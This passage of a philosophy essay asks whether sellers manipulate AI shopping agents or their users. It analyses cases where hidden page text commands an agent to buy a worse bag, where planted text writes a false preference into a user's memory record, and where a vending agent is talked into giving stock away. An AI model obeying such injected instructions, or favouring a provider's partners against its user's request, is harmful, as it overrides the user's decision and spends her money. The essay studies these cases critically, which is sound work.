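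Neither the false warning nor the invisible command reveals a reason to choose B, so on Klenk's account both manipulate any target that can respond to reasons. The true badge passes the second condition if popularity is some evidence of quality. The other condition is harder to pass, because it requires that the seller would take the badge down if it stopped being informative but still sold bags. Many sellers presumably wouldn't, so much ordinary advertising also counts as manipulation on this account. Klenk can accept this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. He also exempts a marketer who puts up a poster about a medicine's actual benefits, even if the marketer doesn't care about its readers' aims.

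Klenk also imagines someone who can influence Mr Spock, the relentlessly logical officer in *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Every proof would reveal reasons to Spock, but Klenk thinks the sender might still manipulate him, since a person can put good arguments to bad use. An agent that read only verified weights and prices would be in a similar position. If Klenk is right, making agents more rational would protect them from false claims and hidden commands, but someone could still manipulate them.

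### Comparison with a considered choice

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation by its effects instead of its methods or motives. He calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move the addressee's choice further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Under these conditions, she has been given all the publicly available information relevant to the choice and enough time to think, given the choice's difficulty, though she may still reason badly. Tarsney wants a standard that researchers could at least roughly test without first deciding which values or beliefs are correct.

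He wrote the definition for statements that AI systems make to people, partly to avoid having to say what an AI system intends. Case 5 reverses the roles, with a human speaker and an AI addressee. The test would go like this:

1. Have the agent choose many times from a page without the cue.
2. Add the cue and see whether its choices shift.
3. Give the agent all the public information about both bags, including who wrote each part of the page, and plenty of room to reason. Ask which bag it endorses for this user.
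4. If the cue tends to move choices away from that bag, it is manipulative.

Tarsney thinks this kind of direct comparison is unrealistic at scale when the addressees are people, because evaluating one model's statements would take thousands of hours of human work. If the addressee is an agent, the comparison would take little more than computing time.

Bag A is lighter, so an informed agent should endorse A. Each of the three cues, including the true badge, is then manipulative if and only if it tends to move the agent to B. The lie in case 5 therefore isn't manipulative when the agent ignores stock warnings. That result is lenient, but the seller has still lied, and deceiving someone can be a separate wrong.

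The agent's considered choice may also be less stable than the test needs. An item's position affects agents' choices even in a plain list, so the order in which step 3 presents the facts could change the answer. Averaging over many orders would help, but it would still be unclear whose standpoint the endorsement expresses. A person endorses a choice based on what she cares about, whereas the agent has only the user's request. It may make more sense to ask what the user would endorse, but that would test whether the seller has manipulated her rather than the agent.

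### Sellers who don't mean to manipulate

Suppose the seller of B never decides to lie. The seller's software writes hundreds of versions of the product page, shows them to visiting agents and keeps whichever sells the most bags. The seller hasn't read the winning version, which includes the line "Only two left."

Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two meanings of the claim that manipulation requires intention. It may mean that the manipulator must be able to form intentions and act on them, which rules out much software but not the seller. It may also mean that the manipulator must have a particular intention, as in Noggle's trickery account. As Werner (2024) describes that account in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, the manipulator intentionally influences the target's attitudes so that they fall short of what they should be. This seller wants sales and has no view about what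 the agent should believe, so the account doesn't apply. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) presents this as a general weakness of the trickery approach now that AI systems can produce manipulative content without anyone having planned it.

Some philosophers require less. Marcia Baron argues that manipulation seems to require some intention, because it would be odd to apologise for having manipulated someone without meaning to. But in her view it is enough to want to get one's way with someone and to be reckless about the means, and the manipulator need not be aware of this intention. The seller fits this description well.

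Klenk's view gives the same verdict for a different reason. In Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that influence can be non-accidental because of its function, even if nobody intended it. The winning page is used because it sells, and it would be used whether or not it revealed any reasons. Tarsney's test concerns only effects, so the seller's state of mind doesn't matter.

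Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives a harder example, in which an engineer builds an algorithm to direct people to videos and advertisements that already interest them, but it manipulates viewers in a way the engineer did not foresee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have proposed several responses to such cases. One is to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, and another is to keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates. Others are to call the algorithm's influence "manipulation-like" or to attribute the manipulation to a designer who took too little care.

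The last answer seems right for the seller. A search for whatever sells will turn up false claims if nothing rules them out, and a seller can easily check the page before publishing it. A seller who reads a false warning and leaves it up is worse than reckless. But a seller who tests only different orders of the same true facts is much less to blame, even if the winning order works because of some quirk of the model.

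### Is it only a figure of speech?

We talk about manipulating sticks, aircraft controls and the variables in an experiment without implying that anyone has done wrong. Manipulating an agent may be manipulation only in this sense. Someone who picks a lock moves its pins to where the key would have put them, and the lock opens as its maker designed it to. The owner may have a serious complaint, but nobody has tricked the lock. Similarly, the invisible text puts the agent into the state that a genuine instruction would have put it into, and the agent carries out the instruction as its provider designed it to.

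Joel Rudinow gives the example of a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, who takes him to hospital and asks staff to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him. The man has deceived the officer but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, has only gamed the system with the psychiatrist. An agent that follows any instruction on a page may be more like the hospital's rules than the officer.

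The strongest argument for the figurative reading concerns why manipulation is objectionable. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers". Shlomo Cohen goes further, holding that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating someone like a mechanism. This insults a person because she isn't a mechanism and could have been reasoned with. But an AI agent, on this argument, is a mechanism, so operating it like one treats it as what it is, and the word "manipulation" loses the moral force it got from the metaphor.

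The case for the literal reading begins with the fact that an agent, unlike a lock being picked, often responds to what a sentence means. In the experiments, a recommendation from audio experts influenced agents far more when they were choosing headphones than when they were choosing a coffee machine, and expert endorsements lost nearly all their effect once agents learned that the user distrusted experts. Predicting these results requires knowing what the words mean and how they bear on the purchase. When the false stock warning works, it works in the same way, and it could fool a human personal shopper for the same reason. The human may be conscious and the agent may not, but that difference doesn't explain why either of them bought the bag.

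This also answers the lock analogy. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator exploits the target's capacity to respond to reasons, rather than switching it off, and turns it to the manipulator's own ends. Something similar happens in case 6, where the seller exploits the ability to read and follow instructions that makes the agent useful to its user. The text bypassed a comparison the agent had to make, between 1.9 kg and 2.6 kg, whereas a lock has no such comparison to bypass.

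None of this shows that agents have beliefs in the full sense. Tarsney calls it highly controversial whether present systems have mental states at all, and he expects that what an AI system wants will be harder to establish than what it believes. But the explanation of the purchase requires only that the system usually responds to the reasons relevant to its task, and that the influence works by making it fail to do so. On that basis, "manipulate" describes cases 5 and 6 literally.

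The figurative reading is more convincing on the moral question. Nothing in the experiments suggests that an agent is entitled to be reasoned with, as a person is. Klenk thinks that manipulating children becomes less acceptable as they grow into fuller agents. Today's shopping agents might be near the bottom of such a scale, or not on it. So a seller can literally manipulate an agent and, as far as anyone knows, not wrong it.

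### The user's complaint

Something has moral standing if it matters morally in its own right, so that others can wrong it. Whether any AI system has moral standing is an open question, but the user's complaint doesn't depend on the answer. A grocer who rests a thumb on the scale cheats the customer, whether or not scales can be deceived. Similarly, if the seller of B owed the user an honest page, the false stock warning breaches that duty even if the agent is only a tool.

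Case 7 makes the two questions easier to tell apart. The provider has explicitly instructed the agent to favour partner brands, and the agent complies. Perhaps nobody has tricked the agent, but the user, who thought it was looking for the lightest bag, may still have a serious complaint. Conversely, a user might post a false stock warning on a test page to see whether her own agent falls for it. If it does, she has manipulated the agent without wronging anyone.

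On one account, whether an agent is manipulated can depend on whether its user is wronged. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* separates manipulating from being manipulated, and holds that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. If an agent has no rights, the injustice that explains its purchase must be done to someone else, most plausibly the user. We would then have to know whether the seller had wronged her before we could say that the agent's behaviour was manipulated. The seller may have wronged her without manipulating her, since she may never have seen the page.

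The table shows whether the agent counts as manipulated on each account, assuming that the agent has the capacity in the second column and that the cue works.

| Account | What the agent needs | Case 4: true badge | Case 5: false stock warning | Case 6: invisible text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Ability to notice and report influences | Only if the agent misses the badge's effect | Manipulation | Manipulation if the agent mistakes who wrote it |
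| Failure to engage reflection (Sunstein) | Some process of deliberation | Probably not | Unclear | Manipulation |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | States that work like beliefs | Only if the seller means it to distract | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Responsiveness to reasons | Manipulation if the seller would keep an uninformative badge | Manipulation | Manipulation |
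| Considered choice (Tarsney) | A stable choice under better conditions | Manipulation if it tends to shift choices to B | Manipulation if it tends to shift choices to B | Manipulation if it tends to shift choices to B |

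## Whether steering the agent manipulates the user

If a seller can manipulate an agent without wronging it, any complaint has to come from someone else, and the obvious person is the user. She might well say "they manipulated me". For that to be literally true, manipulation has to pass from the agent to the person who sent it. Take the seller of bag B, whose false stock warning or invisible command gets the agent to buy a bag 700 grams heavier than bag A, when the user asked for the lightest. The simplest argument that this seller manipulates the user runs as follows:

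1. The seller changes the agent's pick by means unrelated to the merits of the bags.
2. The agent's pick is the user's choice.
3. Corrupting the process by which someone chooses is manipulating that person.
4. So the seller manipulates the user.

Premise 1 is true of both tactics, since neither is relevant to which bag is lighter. It is false of a price cut, and an accurate "best seller" badge is a borderline case.

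The word "choice" can mean the thing chosen or the act of choosing. If a diner tells a friend "order for me", the dish is hers, and she has to pay for it even if she would have picked the fish. But her friend did the choosing. Premise 3 is about the act of choosing, so premise 2 has to mean that when the agent compares the bags, the user is in some sense comparing them. If premise 2 means only that she owns the result, the conclusion doesn't follow. Work on representation, the mind and tools offers three ways to defend premise 2, though little of it concerns steered agents.

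### Acting in the user's name

Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, calls someone a natural person when his words and actions count as his own, and a "feigned or artificial person" when they represent someone else's. He notes that the Latin *persona* meant a disguise or a stage mask, and he compares a representative who acts with authority to an actor. Whoever gave the authority is the author, who owns what the actor does. On this view, if a user authorises an agent to buy a suitcase, the purchase counts as the user's own act.

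Edlich and Vandieken, in *Acting on Behalf of Another*, describe more exactly what a representative takes over. She acts on claims, duties and powers that derive from someone else's, and within some domain she stands in that person's place. A lawyer can accept terms for a client, or bind him to a contract, because he gave her that power. She can act on his behalf without doing it for his sake, and even against his interests. A shopping agent fits this description only in part. A client usually can't negotiate for himself as long as his lawyer has authority to negotiate, but a user can open the shop's website and buy bag A while her agent is still looking.

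Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, apply the idea of delegated authority to AI agents. They object to platforms that block agents, often in secret, and argue that a person entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. The agent needs no entitlement of its own, because it is her means of exercising hers. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't make them. The surrogate exercises the patient's authority, so anyone who blocks the surrogate blocks that authority. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly describes agents as "account-level proxies", through which users exercise rights they already have.

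Both works are about access. The surrogate argument extends to steering only if misleading the surrogate also misleads the patient. Suppose a salesman lies to a surrogate about a drug's side effects while the patient is unconscious. He has interfered with the patient's authority over her treatment, but she believes nothing false about the drug. Blocking a surrogate also blocks the patient because authority is a standing to decide, which others can obstruct without affecting what the patient believes. False beliefs don't pass from surrogate to patient in this way.

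*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a real business with a vending agent run by the AI model Claude. Over three weeks, people talked the agent into giving items away and setting prices to zero, until the business went broke. The owner bore the losses, but it would be odd to say that anyone had talked the owner into giving the stock away.

The limits of the agent's authority also cause trouble for premise 2 in the most blatant cases of steering. Hobbes held that a covenant does not bind a person if his representative made it against or beyond the authority he gave. Pattison and colleagues similarly treat the agent as the user's means only so long as it keeps to the scope she authorised and the purposes she set. If a user asks for the lightest bag and her agent obeys a hidden command to buy the heavier one, it has arguably left that scope. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in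 *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, discuss attackers who pose as colleagues or invent emergencies to steer an agent towards actions that its user "did not meaningfully authorize". They call one of the resulting harms "the distortion of delegated agency". That seems accurate, but if the user did not authorise the purchase, her authority can't be what makes it her choice. If she had asked only for "a good suitcase", bag B would have been within the agent's authority and the purchase would clearly have been hers, but it would be harder to say how it went against anything she had decided.

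A definition in *Vicarious Actions and Social Teleology* raises a further problem for premise 2. According to the paper, someone acts vicariously when she responds to another person's demand and that person knew the demand was likely to succeed. The other person's purposes then help to explain what she does. If software can act in this sense, the user's request explains why the agent bought a suitcase. But the invisible text is also a demand, and the seller may have tested it and known that it would probably work. The seller's purposes would then explain why the agent bought B instead of A, so the agent would have been acting for the seller in choosing B.

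### The agent as part of the user's mind

A more literal version of premise 2 comes from the philosophy of mind. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a person's surroundings sometimes play an active part in thinking. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells their best-known example, about two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has a memory impairment, relies on a notebook in which he has written the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that both believe the museum is on 53rd Street, and that the notebook is part of what makes this true of Otto.

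Gertler finds two claims in their argument. The first is that a device can do some of a person's processing, as a calculator might for someone who keeps it clipped to her and always uses it. The second, which Gertler considers more contentious, is that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. Both could be relevant to an AI agent, because it compares products and may also record what the user likes.

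If the agent were part of the user's mind, premise 2 would be true in the sense the argument requires. A false stock warning that fooled the agent would have fooled her, much as changing the address in Otto's notebook would change what Otto believes, even before he next opened it. Philosophers have already drawn similar moral conclusions about other devices. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* quotes Chalmers as writing that, if the extended-mind view is right, stealing his smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft. Carter and Palermos argue in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* that intentionally harming a part of a person responsible for her mental faculties is personal assault, and that a device can be such a part if it is properly integrated with the rest of her thinking. They conclude that intentionally compromising such a device is plausibly an assault on her. In *Review of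 Cyborg Rights*, which discusses Palermos's later book on the subject, Capriati (2026) warns that rethinking personal integrity in this way could group together things that should be kept distinct.

Carter and Palermos set a demanding test for integration, however, and an agent that shops alone fails it. The person and the device must affect each other continuously, so that nobody could separate the inputs of one from the outputs of the other. A blind person's cane passes, and so do pen and paper when someone uses them to work through a hard mathematical problem. A shopping list fails even though the shopper relies on it, because it affects her when she reads it but she doesn't affect it in return. A user who sends her agent one instruction and gets back one order confirmation is in much the same position as the shopper with her list.

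A user who spends half an hour with the agent, ruling out bags, asking about wheels and revising her budget, is more plausibly thinking with it. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that people by nature build hybrid thinking systems, which "fluidly incorporate non-biological resources". That may well describe the half-hour conversation, but not someone who hands over the job and goes to bed. So the extended-mind view supports premise 2 best when the user takes part in the choice, though her case needs that support least, since the seller's claims are likely to reach her during the conversation.

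In a passage that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes, Clark writes that the human organism remains "the core and currently the most active element" of human thinking, even when the thinking extends beyond it. In a fully delegated purchase, however, the agent is the most active element. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* questions Clark's picture and suggests that a machine could be at the centre, with its processing extending into people. The user would then be a component of the agent's thinking, which isn't what she means when she calls the purchase her choice.

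The notebook comparison better fits a tactic in which hidden text gets the agent to add "prefers brand B" to a record of the user's tastes, which it consults whenever she shops. *Enacting Media* gives reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility as examples of conditions under which a device might count as part of someone's mind, and a record that she checks and uses every day might meet them. If it does, the seller has changed one of her standing preferences while she was doing something else. But Otto trusts his notebook because he wrote in it himself, and the user neither wrote this entry nor agreed to it, so it seems more natural to say that the record is now wrong about her than that her preference has changed.

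A user may still feel that the agent's picks are her own. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical draft, predicts that people will experience the actions of a highly personalised agent as continuous with their own will. Its example is an investor whose agent, trained on three years of her transactions, makes trades that feel like hers. Even if the prediction is right, a user who looks at bag B and thinks "just what I would have picked" is wrong about what happened, and feeling that the choice was hers makes the steering harder to notice.

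### The agent as an instrument

Perhaps the agent is a tool for the user, rather than her representative or part of her mind. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, treats machines that make decisions, but can't be morally responsible for them, as extensions of the agency of the humans they act for. She cites Sebastian Köhler's work on artificial agents as instruments. Pattison and colleagues also call the agent a tool, like the browser a person chooses. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, compares the user's policy about what the agent may do to a program, and the agent to the system that runs it.

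The grocer's rigged scale makes this view attractive because the person the grocer deceives is the customer. But the deception depends on her reading the dial. If the scale had no dial and simply weighed the apples and charged her card, she would still pay too much, but the false weight would play no part in her decision to buy.

An action someone performs through an instrument can be her own even if she didn't choose everything that happened along the way. If a rival hides a magnet behind a dartboard and bends a player's throw, it is still her throw, and the dart counts towards her score wherever it lands. The rival has interfered with the throw but hasn't changed her decision about where to aim. Similarly, the user made her choice when she asked for the lightest bag under $200, and that decision was sound. On the program view, the seller interfered with her program as it ran, after she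 had written it.

The instrument view also fits badly with the argument that the seller manipulated the agent, because that argument relied on the agent responding to reasons, which a mere tool does not do. The more the agent resembles a scale, the less choosing it does in turning the request into a purchase, and the less there is for a seller to corrupt. If the agent does make choices, we need some further reason to count those choices as the user's.

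### Whose proxy the agent is

All three views assume that the agent is the user's proxy. Thoma points out that this is often unclear. A machine that makes decisions on people's behalf might be a proxy for its user, who would otherwise have faced the choice herself. Or it might be a proxy for its designer, its distributor or a regulator, who can control the behavior of many such machines at once. Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whose proxy the machine should be.

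The answer can change what the machine ought to do. In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre has a single team, which it can send either to an accident where one person will certainly be saved or to another where it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. Suppose, though, that a designer has to settle 100 such cases at once, all in the same way. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100, so the cautious policy looks unreasonable from the designer's position.

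Shopping agents could face the same problem with lower stakes. Suppose a bag costs $150 from a well-known shop and $120 from an unknown seller who, one time in ten, takes the money and sends nothing. A buyer who loses her $120 then has to pay $150 at the well-known shop. Buying from the unknown seller first costs $135 on average ($120 + 0.1 × $150), $15 less than the safe option. A provider whose agents make a million such purchases would save users about $15 million by always taking the risk. But a user who needs one bag for a flight in two days may prefer to pay $150. If her agent takes the risk because the provider set it to, the choice reflects the provider's attitude to risk, not hers. Premise 2 is doubtful even here, where nobody has steered the agent towards a particular product.

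Thoma thinks the user's position and the designer's may call for different decisions, so we can't avoid the problem by calling the machine a proxy for everyone involved. She describes an arrangement, similar to that of many shopping agents, in which designers try to build a machine that decides as its users would want on reflection, but give the users no control over the design. The machine should then decide from the user's position, although the designers may still bear much of the responsibility for its decisions. Letting users adjust how the agent handles risk would give them more control and strengthen the case for calling its choices theirs.

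The moral proxy problem matters most in case 7, where the provider has told the agent to favour partner brands. If the agent is the user's proxy, the provider has made her own representative act against her request. If it is the provider's proxy, it is more like a shop assistant, whose recommendation isn't the customer's choice until she accepts it. Pattison and colleagues defend agents' access to websites partly by arguing that an AI agent, unlike a human delegate, gains no private benefit from that access. But a provider can benefit, and Pattison and colleagues share the concern that platforms will build agents that serve the platforms' interests.

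If the user handed over the purchase because the provider had persuaded her that the agent would consider only her interests, the provider influenced a decision she made herself. It may have manipulated her into delegating, regardless of whose proxy the agent is.

### What reaches the user's mind

Even if premise 2 is true, premise 3 faces an objection. On most definitions, manipulation changes something in the target's own mind, and the seller of bag B may have changed nothing in the user's mind. She wanted the lightest bag before the purchase and still wants it afterwards, and she may never have heard of bag B. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the user learns and when.

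Steering the agent can manipulate a user who keeps the final decision. Suppose that the agent believes the false stock warning, tells her that only two of bag B are left and advises her to order quickly. She approves the purchase because she doesn't want to miss out. The seller has caused her to believe something false in order to sell a bag, which is ordinary manipulation through an intermediary. The agent is like a friend who passes on a rumour in good faith, and the seller is no less responsible for having started it. This is true even if the seller wrote the warning for software to read, provided they expected the claim to influence whoever approved the purchase.

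The invisible command can also mislead her through the summary. The agent might recommend B as the best match for her request, or leave A off the shortlist, which would give her a false idea of her options. If the agent instead told her that the page contained a hidden command and that B was the heavier bag, and she bought B anyway, nobody would have manipulated her.

*When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people interact with language models, notes that having the final say over whether to use an AI's output doesn't by itself give a person control over the resulting action. A user with an approval button can refuse bag B, but if her only information comes from a steered summary, she has no reason to. Some users will tap "approve" without reading, so they form no belief about the stock and are closer to people who weren't consulted at all.

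A human intermediary makes the objection easier to assess. Suppose an executive asks her secretary to book the quietest hotel near a conference. The manager of a rival hotel falsely tells him that the quietest one is having building work done, so he books a room at the rival. The manager has manipulated the secretary. If the secretary repeats the story and the executive agrees to the booking, the manager has manipulated the executive as well. But if she is on a plane and hears nothing until she lands, it would be more accurate to say that the manager lied to her secretary to get her money than to say, as she might, that the hotel "played us".

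The manager can still be fully to blame for the booking, whether or not the manager also manipulated the executive. Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that a person can be fully blameworthy for what someone else freely does if she intentionally creates the conditions for it in a way that causes it. The manager created the conditions for the secretary's decision by lying to him.

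The same things happen in the executive's mind while she is on the plane, whether a secretary or an AI agent makes the booking. So if the manager does not manipulate her by lying to the secretary, the manager does not manipulate her by steering the agent either. People may want to say that she was manipulated in the agent's case because the manipulation otherwise seems to lack a victim. A secretary can resent having been manipulated, but if the software has no moral standing, the user may seem to be the only person who could have been wronged.

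### The sleeping user

When an agent acts on a standing order, the seller's tactic has no contact with the user's mind. Suppose that before going to bed, a user tells her agent to watch for new stock overnight and buy the lightest well-rated cabin bag under $200. At 3:00 the agent reads the invisible text on B's page, and at 3:01 it buys B. The user wakes at 7:00. If the seller manipulated her, we should be able to say when it happened.

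The seller might have manipulated the user at 7:00, when she read the confirmation and took B to be the lightest bag available. The seller is to blame for that false belief, but she formed it four hours after the agent bought the bag as she slept, so it can't explain the purchase. Still, if she could return the bag and keeps it because she thinks it is what she asked for, the seller has influenced her decision through a false belief. If the agent had bought a non-refundable plane ticket, she might have had no decision left to make.

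The manipulation might instead have happened the evening before, when she delegated the purchase because she expected the agent to compare the bags fairly. The seller of B took advantage of that expectation but didn't create it, because it had never communicated with her. The case would be different if the seller had advertised its pages as safe for shopping agents and she had relied on that when she gave the order.

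That leaves 3:01. If the user had died at 2:00, the page, the agent and the purchase would have been the same, and her estate would have paid for the bag. It is hard to believe that the seller would have manipulated a dead woman, yet the sleeping user's mind was no more involved in the purchase than a dead woman's would have been. A defender of the argument could reply that a sleeping person, unlike a dead one, still has plans, and that the agent was carrying one out. That difference may well affect how seriously the seller treated her, but spoiling someone's plan isn't enough to manipulate her. A housemate who switches off her alarm spoils her plan for the morning without manipulating her.

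A broader definition would cover the purchase at 3:01. *“Nudge” in the clinical consultation*, an article about how doctors present options to patients, describes manipulation as influencing a situation to achieve a desired outcome without making this apparent. This doesn't require changing anyone's mind, so the seller's hidden text qualifies. But the description also fits a warehouse worker who secretly swaps bag A for bag B in a parcel. The customer has good reason to complain about the swap, but nobody manipulated her into anything.

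The sleeping user is a hard case because she seems to have lost some control over her own affairs, which is a large part of what people dislike about manipulation. Critics of nudging similarly argued that nudges threaten autonomy. Even if nobody manipulated her, she may have lost some autonomy, depending on what autonomy is.

*Nudges and hard choices*, an article on medical ethics, treats respect for patients' autonomy as respect for their capacity to assess the options and make decisions that match their values. The seller did not impair this capacity in the sleeping user. The user had exercised it when she decided that weight mattered most, set a price limit and handed over the search, and she still had it when she woke. On this reading, the seller left her with a worse bag but did not reduce her autonomy. The user who approved a steered summary is worse off in this respect, because she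 was exercising her capacity to decide on false information from the seller.

Autonomy can also mean authority over one's own affairs, which people keep while they are asleep. Pattison and colleagues use autonomy in a similar sense when they describe delegating to an agent as a way of exercising it. A patient who writes down which treatments she refuses still has a say after she loses consciousness, and a doctor who ignores the document overrides her decision without changing her mind. On this reading, the seller overrode the user's decision to buy the lightest bag. *Assistant or Actor?* reports a pattern of regret about delegating even where there was no error, which suggests that people care about more than whether the agent gets things right.

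Steering threatens the user's authority more when her request is specific, because she has decided more herself. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people judge separately how much work an AI should do and who should have authority over consequential decisions. A user who asks for the lightest bag under $200 has made the main decision and delegated the search. If the seller steers her agent to B, the seller overrides that decision. A user who asks for "a good suitcase" has left most of the judgement to the agent, so steering corrupts the agent's judgement but overrides less of her own decision. In the experiments, specific requests also made badges and endorsements less effective, but a hidden command might still succeed by replacing the request.

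A third meaning of autonomy is independence, or not being subject to someone else's will. Suppose bag A had sold out during the night and the agent had bought B as the next lightest. The user would have received the same bag, but nobody would have imposed anything on her. When the seller's hidden text produces the same result, the seller has decided what she gets, for their own benefit and in a way she couldn't see. Even when two influences are identical, it can matter whose interests they serve. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. It may be supporting her interests if it does so because her vital signs suggest a health risk, but exploiting her if it does so mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rules.

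On two of these three readings, the seller can reduce the sleeping user's autonomy without influencing her mind. That gives her a serious complaint, but it doesn't make premise 3 true of her, because there are ways to take control of someone's affairs other than manipulation. A thief who broke into her account at 3:01 and ordered bag B would have overridden the same decision and imposed the same purchase, but nobody would say the thief had manipulated her.

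## Other ways in which steering the agent can wrong the user

The seller of bag B may wrong the user without manipulating her, just as a thief would by ordering from her account while she sleeps. The main possibilities are that the seller deceived her through the agent, interfered with her use of what is hers, took unfair advantage of her, or caused her a loss. One tactic can do all four, so it helps to see what each complaint requires and when it fails.

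### Deceiving the user through her agent

A seller who gives an agent a false warning that stock is low deceives the user if the warning reaches her in the agent's summary. Nobody should plant a false belief in another person to get something out of her, however many intermediaries pass it on. Similarly, a dealer who winds back a car's odometer deceives the family that eventually buys the car, even if two other dealers own it in between.

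This complaint depends on a false belief, though, and the sleeping user has none until she reads the order confirmation. The belief can still harm her then if it stops her from returning the bag. Buyers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

Whether the seller deceived the buyer or only benefited from her mistake depends on what the seller did to cause it. A seller who makes a command invisible to people presumably doesn't want the buyer to find out about it, whereas a seller has done nothing to mislead anyone if the agent misread an accurate page.

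### Interfering with what is hers

Ripstein's theory of private law, which distinguishes wrongs from harms, supports a complaint that doesn't depend on beliefs. In his view, each person is entitled to decide what her means, chiefly her body and property, are used for. Someone can wrong her by damaging those means or by using them for a purpose she hasn't agreed to. One of his examples is an intruder who lets himself into a stranger's house, naps in her bed on his own clean sheets and leaves no trace.

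Applying this theory to AI agents requires deciding what counts as the user's means. The agent itself may count, even though the provider owns the model and runs it on its own computers, because a hotel guest doesn't own her room either but can still object if a stranger naps in it. The $175 and the power to commit herself to a purchase are more clearly the user's, and she lent both to the agent for one purpose. When the agent follows a hidden command to buy B, it uses them for the seller's purpose instead.

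The seller might answer that it only put words on its own page. But suppose a man hangs a sign on his own fence telling couriers to leave his neighbour's parcels with him. He has taken over a delivery that she arranged, even though he hasn't set foot on her land.

Under the theory, however, nobody has a right to favourable surroundings. A price cut or a true badge changes what the agent finds but leaves it working for the user. The false stock warning is harder to classify, but it seems closer to deception than interference, because the agent is still trying to serve the user, with bad information. Interference fits the hidden command better, because "choose B" is an instruction, which can't be true or false.

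Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops on Amazon's site. A federal appeals court held, on the record before it, that under the main US computer-crime statute, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. The case concerned access rather than steering. But if the user is the one visiting the site, it is easier to see a command planted there as interfering with something she is doing.

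### Taking unfair advantage

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be unfair even to someone who gains from it. A driver stranded in a snowstorm may gladly pay $500 for a tow that normally costs $100, but the tow truck's owner still takes unfair advantage of her. Wertheimer's rough benchmark for a fair price was the price a competitive market would produce.

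A shopping agent can put its user in a milder version of the driver's position. GPT-4o, for example, would accept a price about 22 percent higher for headphones, or about $29 more on a $130 pair, when the description gave the share of buyers who kept them instead of the share who returned them. Both descriptions were true, and neither contained a command. The user may think the headphones are worth $200 and be glad to have them, but she has paid $29 more because of the wording. If the seller found this quirk and set its price to match, she can complain of unfair advantage, though not of deception or interference.

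Wertheimer's benchmark works well for identical headphones, because the pair with the plainer description shows the going price. It is harder to apply to bag B, which has no identical product to compare it with. Few of us mind some ways of profiting from another person's weakness, such as when a collector spots an underpriced print at a flea market. Taking advantage of a weakness also seems to require looking for it, or at least knowing about it. A seller who wrote "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" years before shopping agents existed may benefit from the quirk today without having exploited anyone.

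### Causing a loss

The steering cost the user $35 and left her with a heavier bag, but causing a loss isn't a wrong in itself. Common-law courts usually refuse compensation even for financial loss caused by carelessness, unless the careless person had damaged something or taken on some responsibility to the person who lost money. The size of the loss is better evidence of what the seller owes the user, once some other argument has shown that the seller wronged her.

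To measure the loss, we need to know what the agent would have bought without the hidden text. We could only guess this for a human shopper, but an agent can make the same choice again with the text removed. Suppose it then picks A in 80 runs out of 100 and B in the other 20, whereas with the text it always picks B. The text's expected cost to the user is 80 percent of $35, or $28, because she might have ended up with B anyway.

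### Three cases that separate the complaints

Suppose that bag B turns out equally good. The listing gave an outdated weight, the bag actually weighs 1.9 kg, and a voucher at checkout cut the price to $140. The user has lost nothing and paid a fair price, so she can't complain of loss or, very plausibly, of unfair advantage. But if the agent bought B because of a hidden command, the seller still used her money and authority for its own purpose, as the intruder used the bed. Her complaint may seem minor, and she could claim little compensation, but she could still reasonably want the seller to stop. Courts treat harmless trespass similarly, finding for the owner and awarding a token sum.

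Now suppose that the agent recognises the invisible text as an injection, ignores it and buys A. The seller has tried and failed to take over the purchase, and the user believes nothing false. It isn't clear that the seller has wronged her in particular, since it wrote the text for every agent that might visit and didn't know she existed. One could argue that the attempt wronged her because it showed contempt for her rights, or that she only has a right against interference that succeeds. Either way, there is a good reason to punish the attempt, because the next agent might obey. The user may also have a small complaint if her agent had to spend longer checking pages, or stopped using a marketplace where she would have found a better bag.

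In the third case, the user loses to honest hard bargaining. The seller of B negotiates through its own agent, which would accept $150 if it had to. The seller's agent truthfully says it won't discuss its lowest price, waits, and closes the deal at $185. The user has paid $35 more than she needed to, which equals the original price difference between the two bags. But nobody lied to her agent or diverted it from its task. She could call the seller's advantage unfair only if negotiating better were unfair in itself, and people who bargain for themselves don't generally think it is.

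### Weak agents and weak locks

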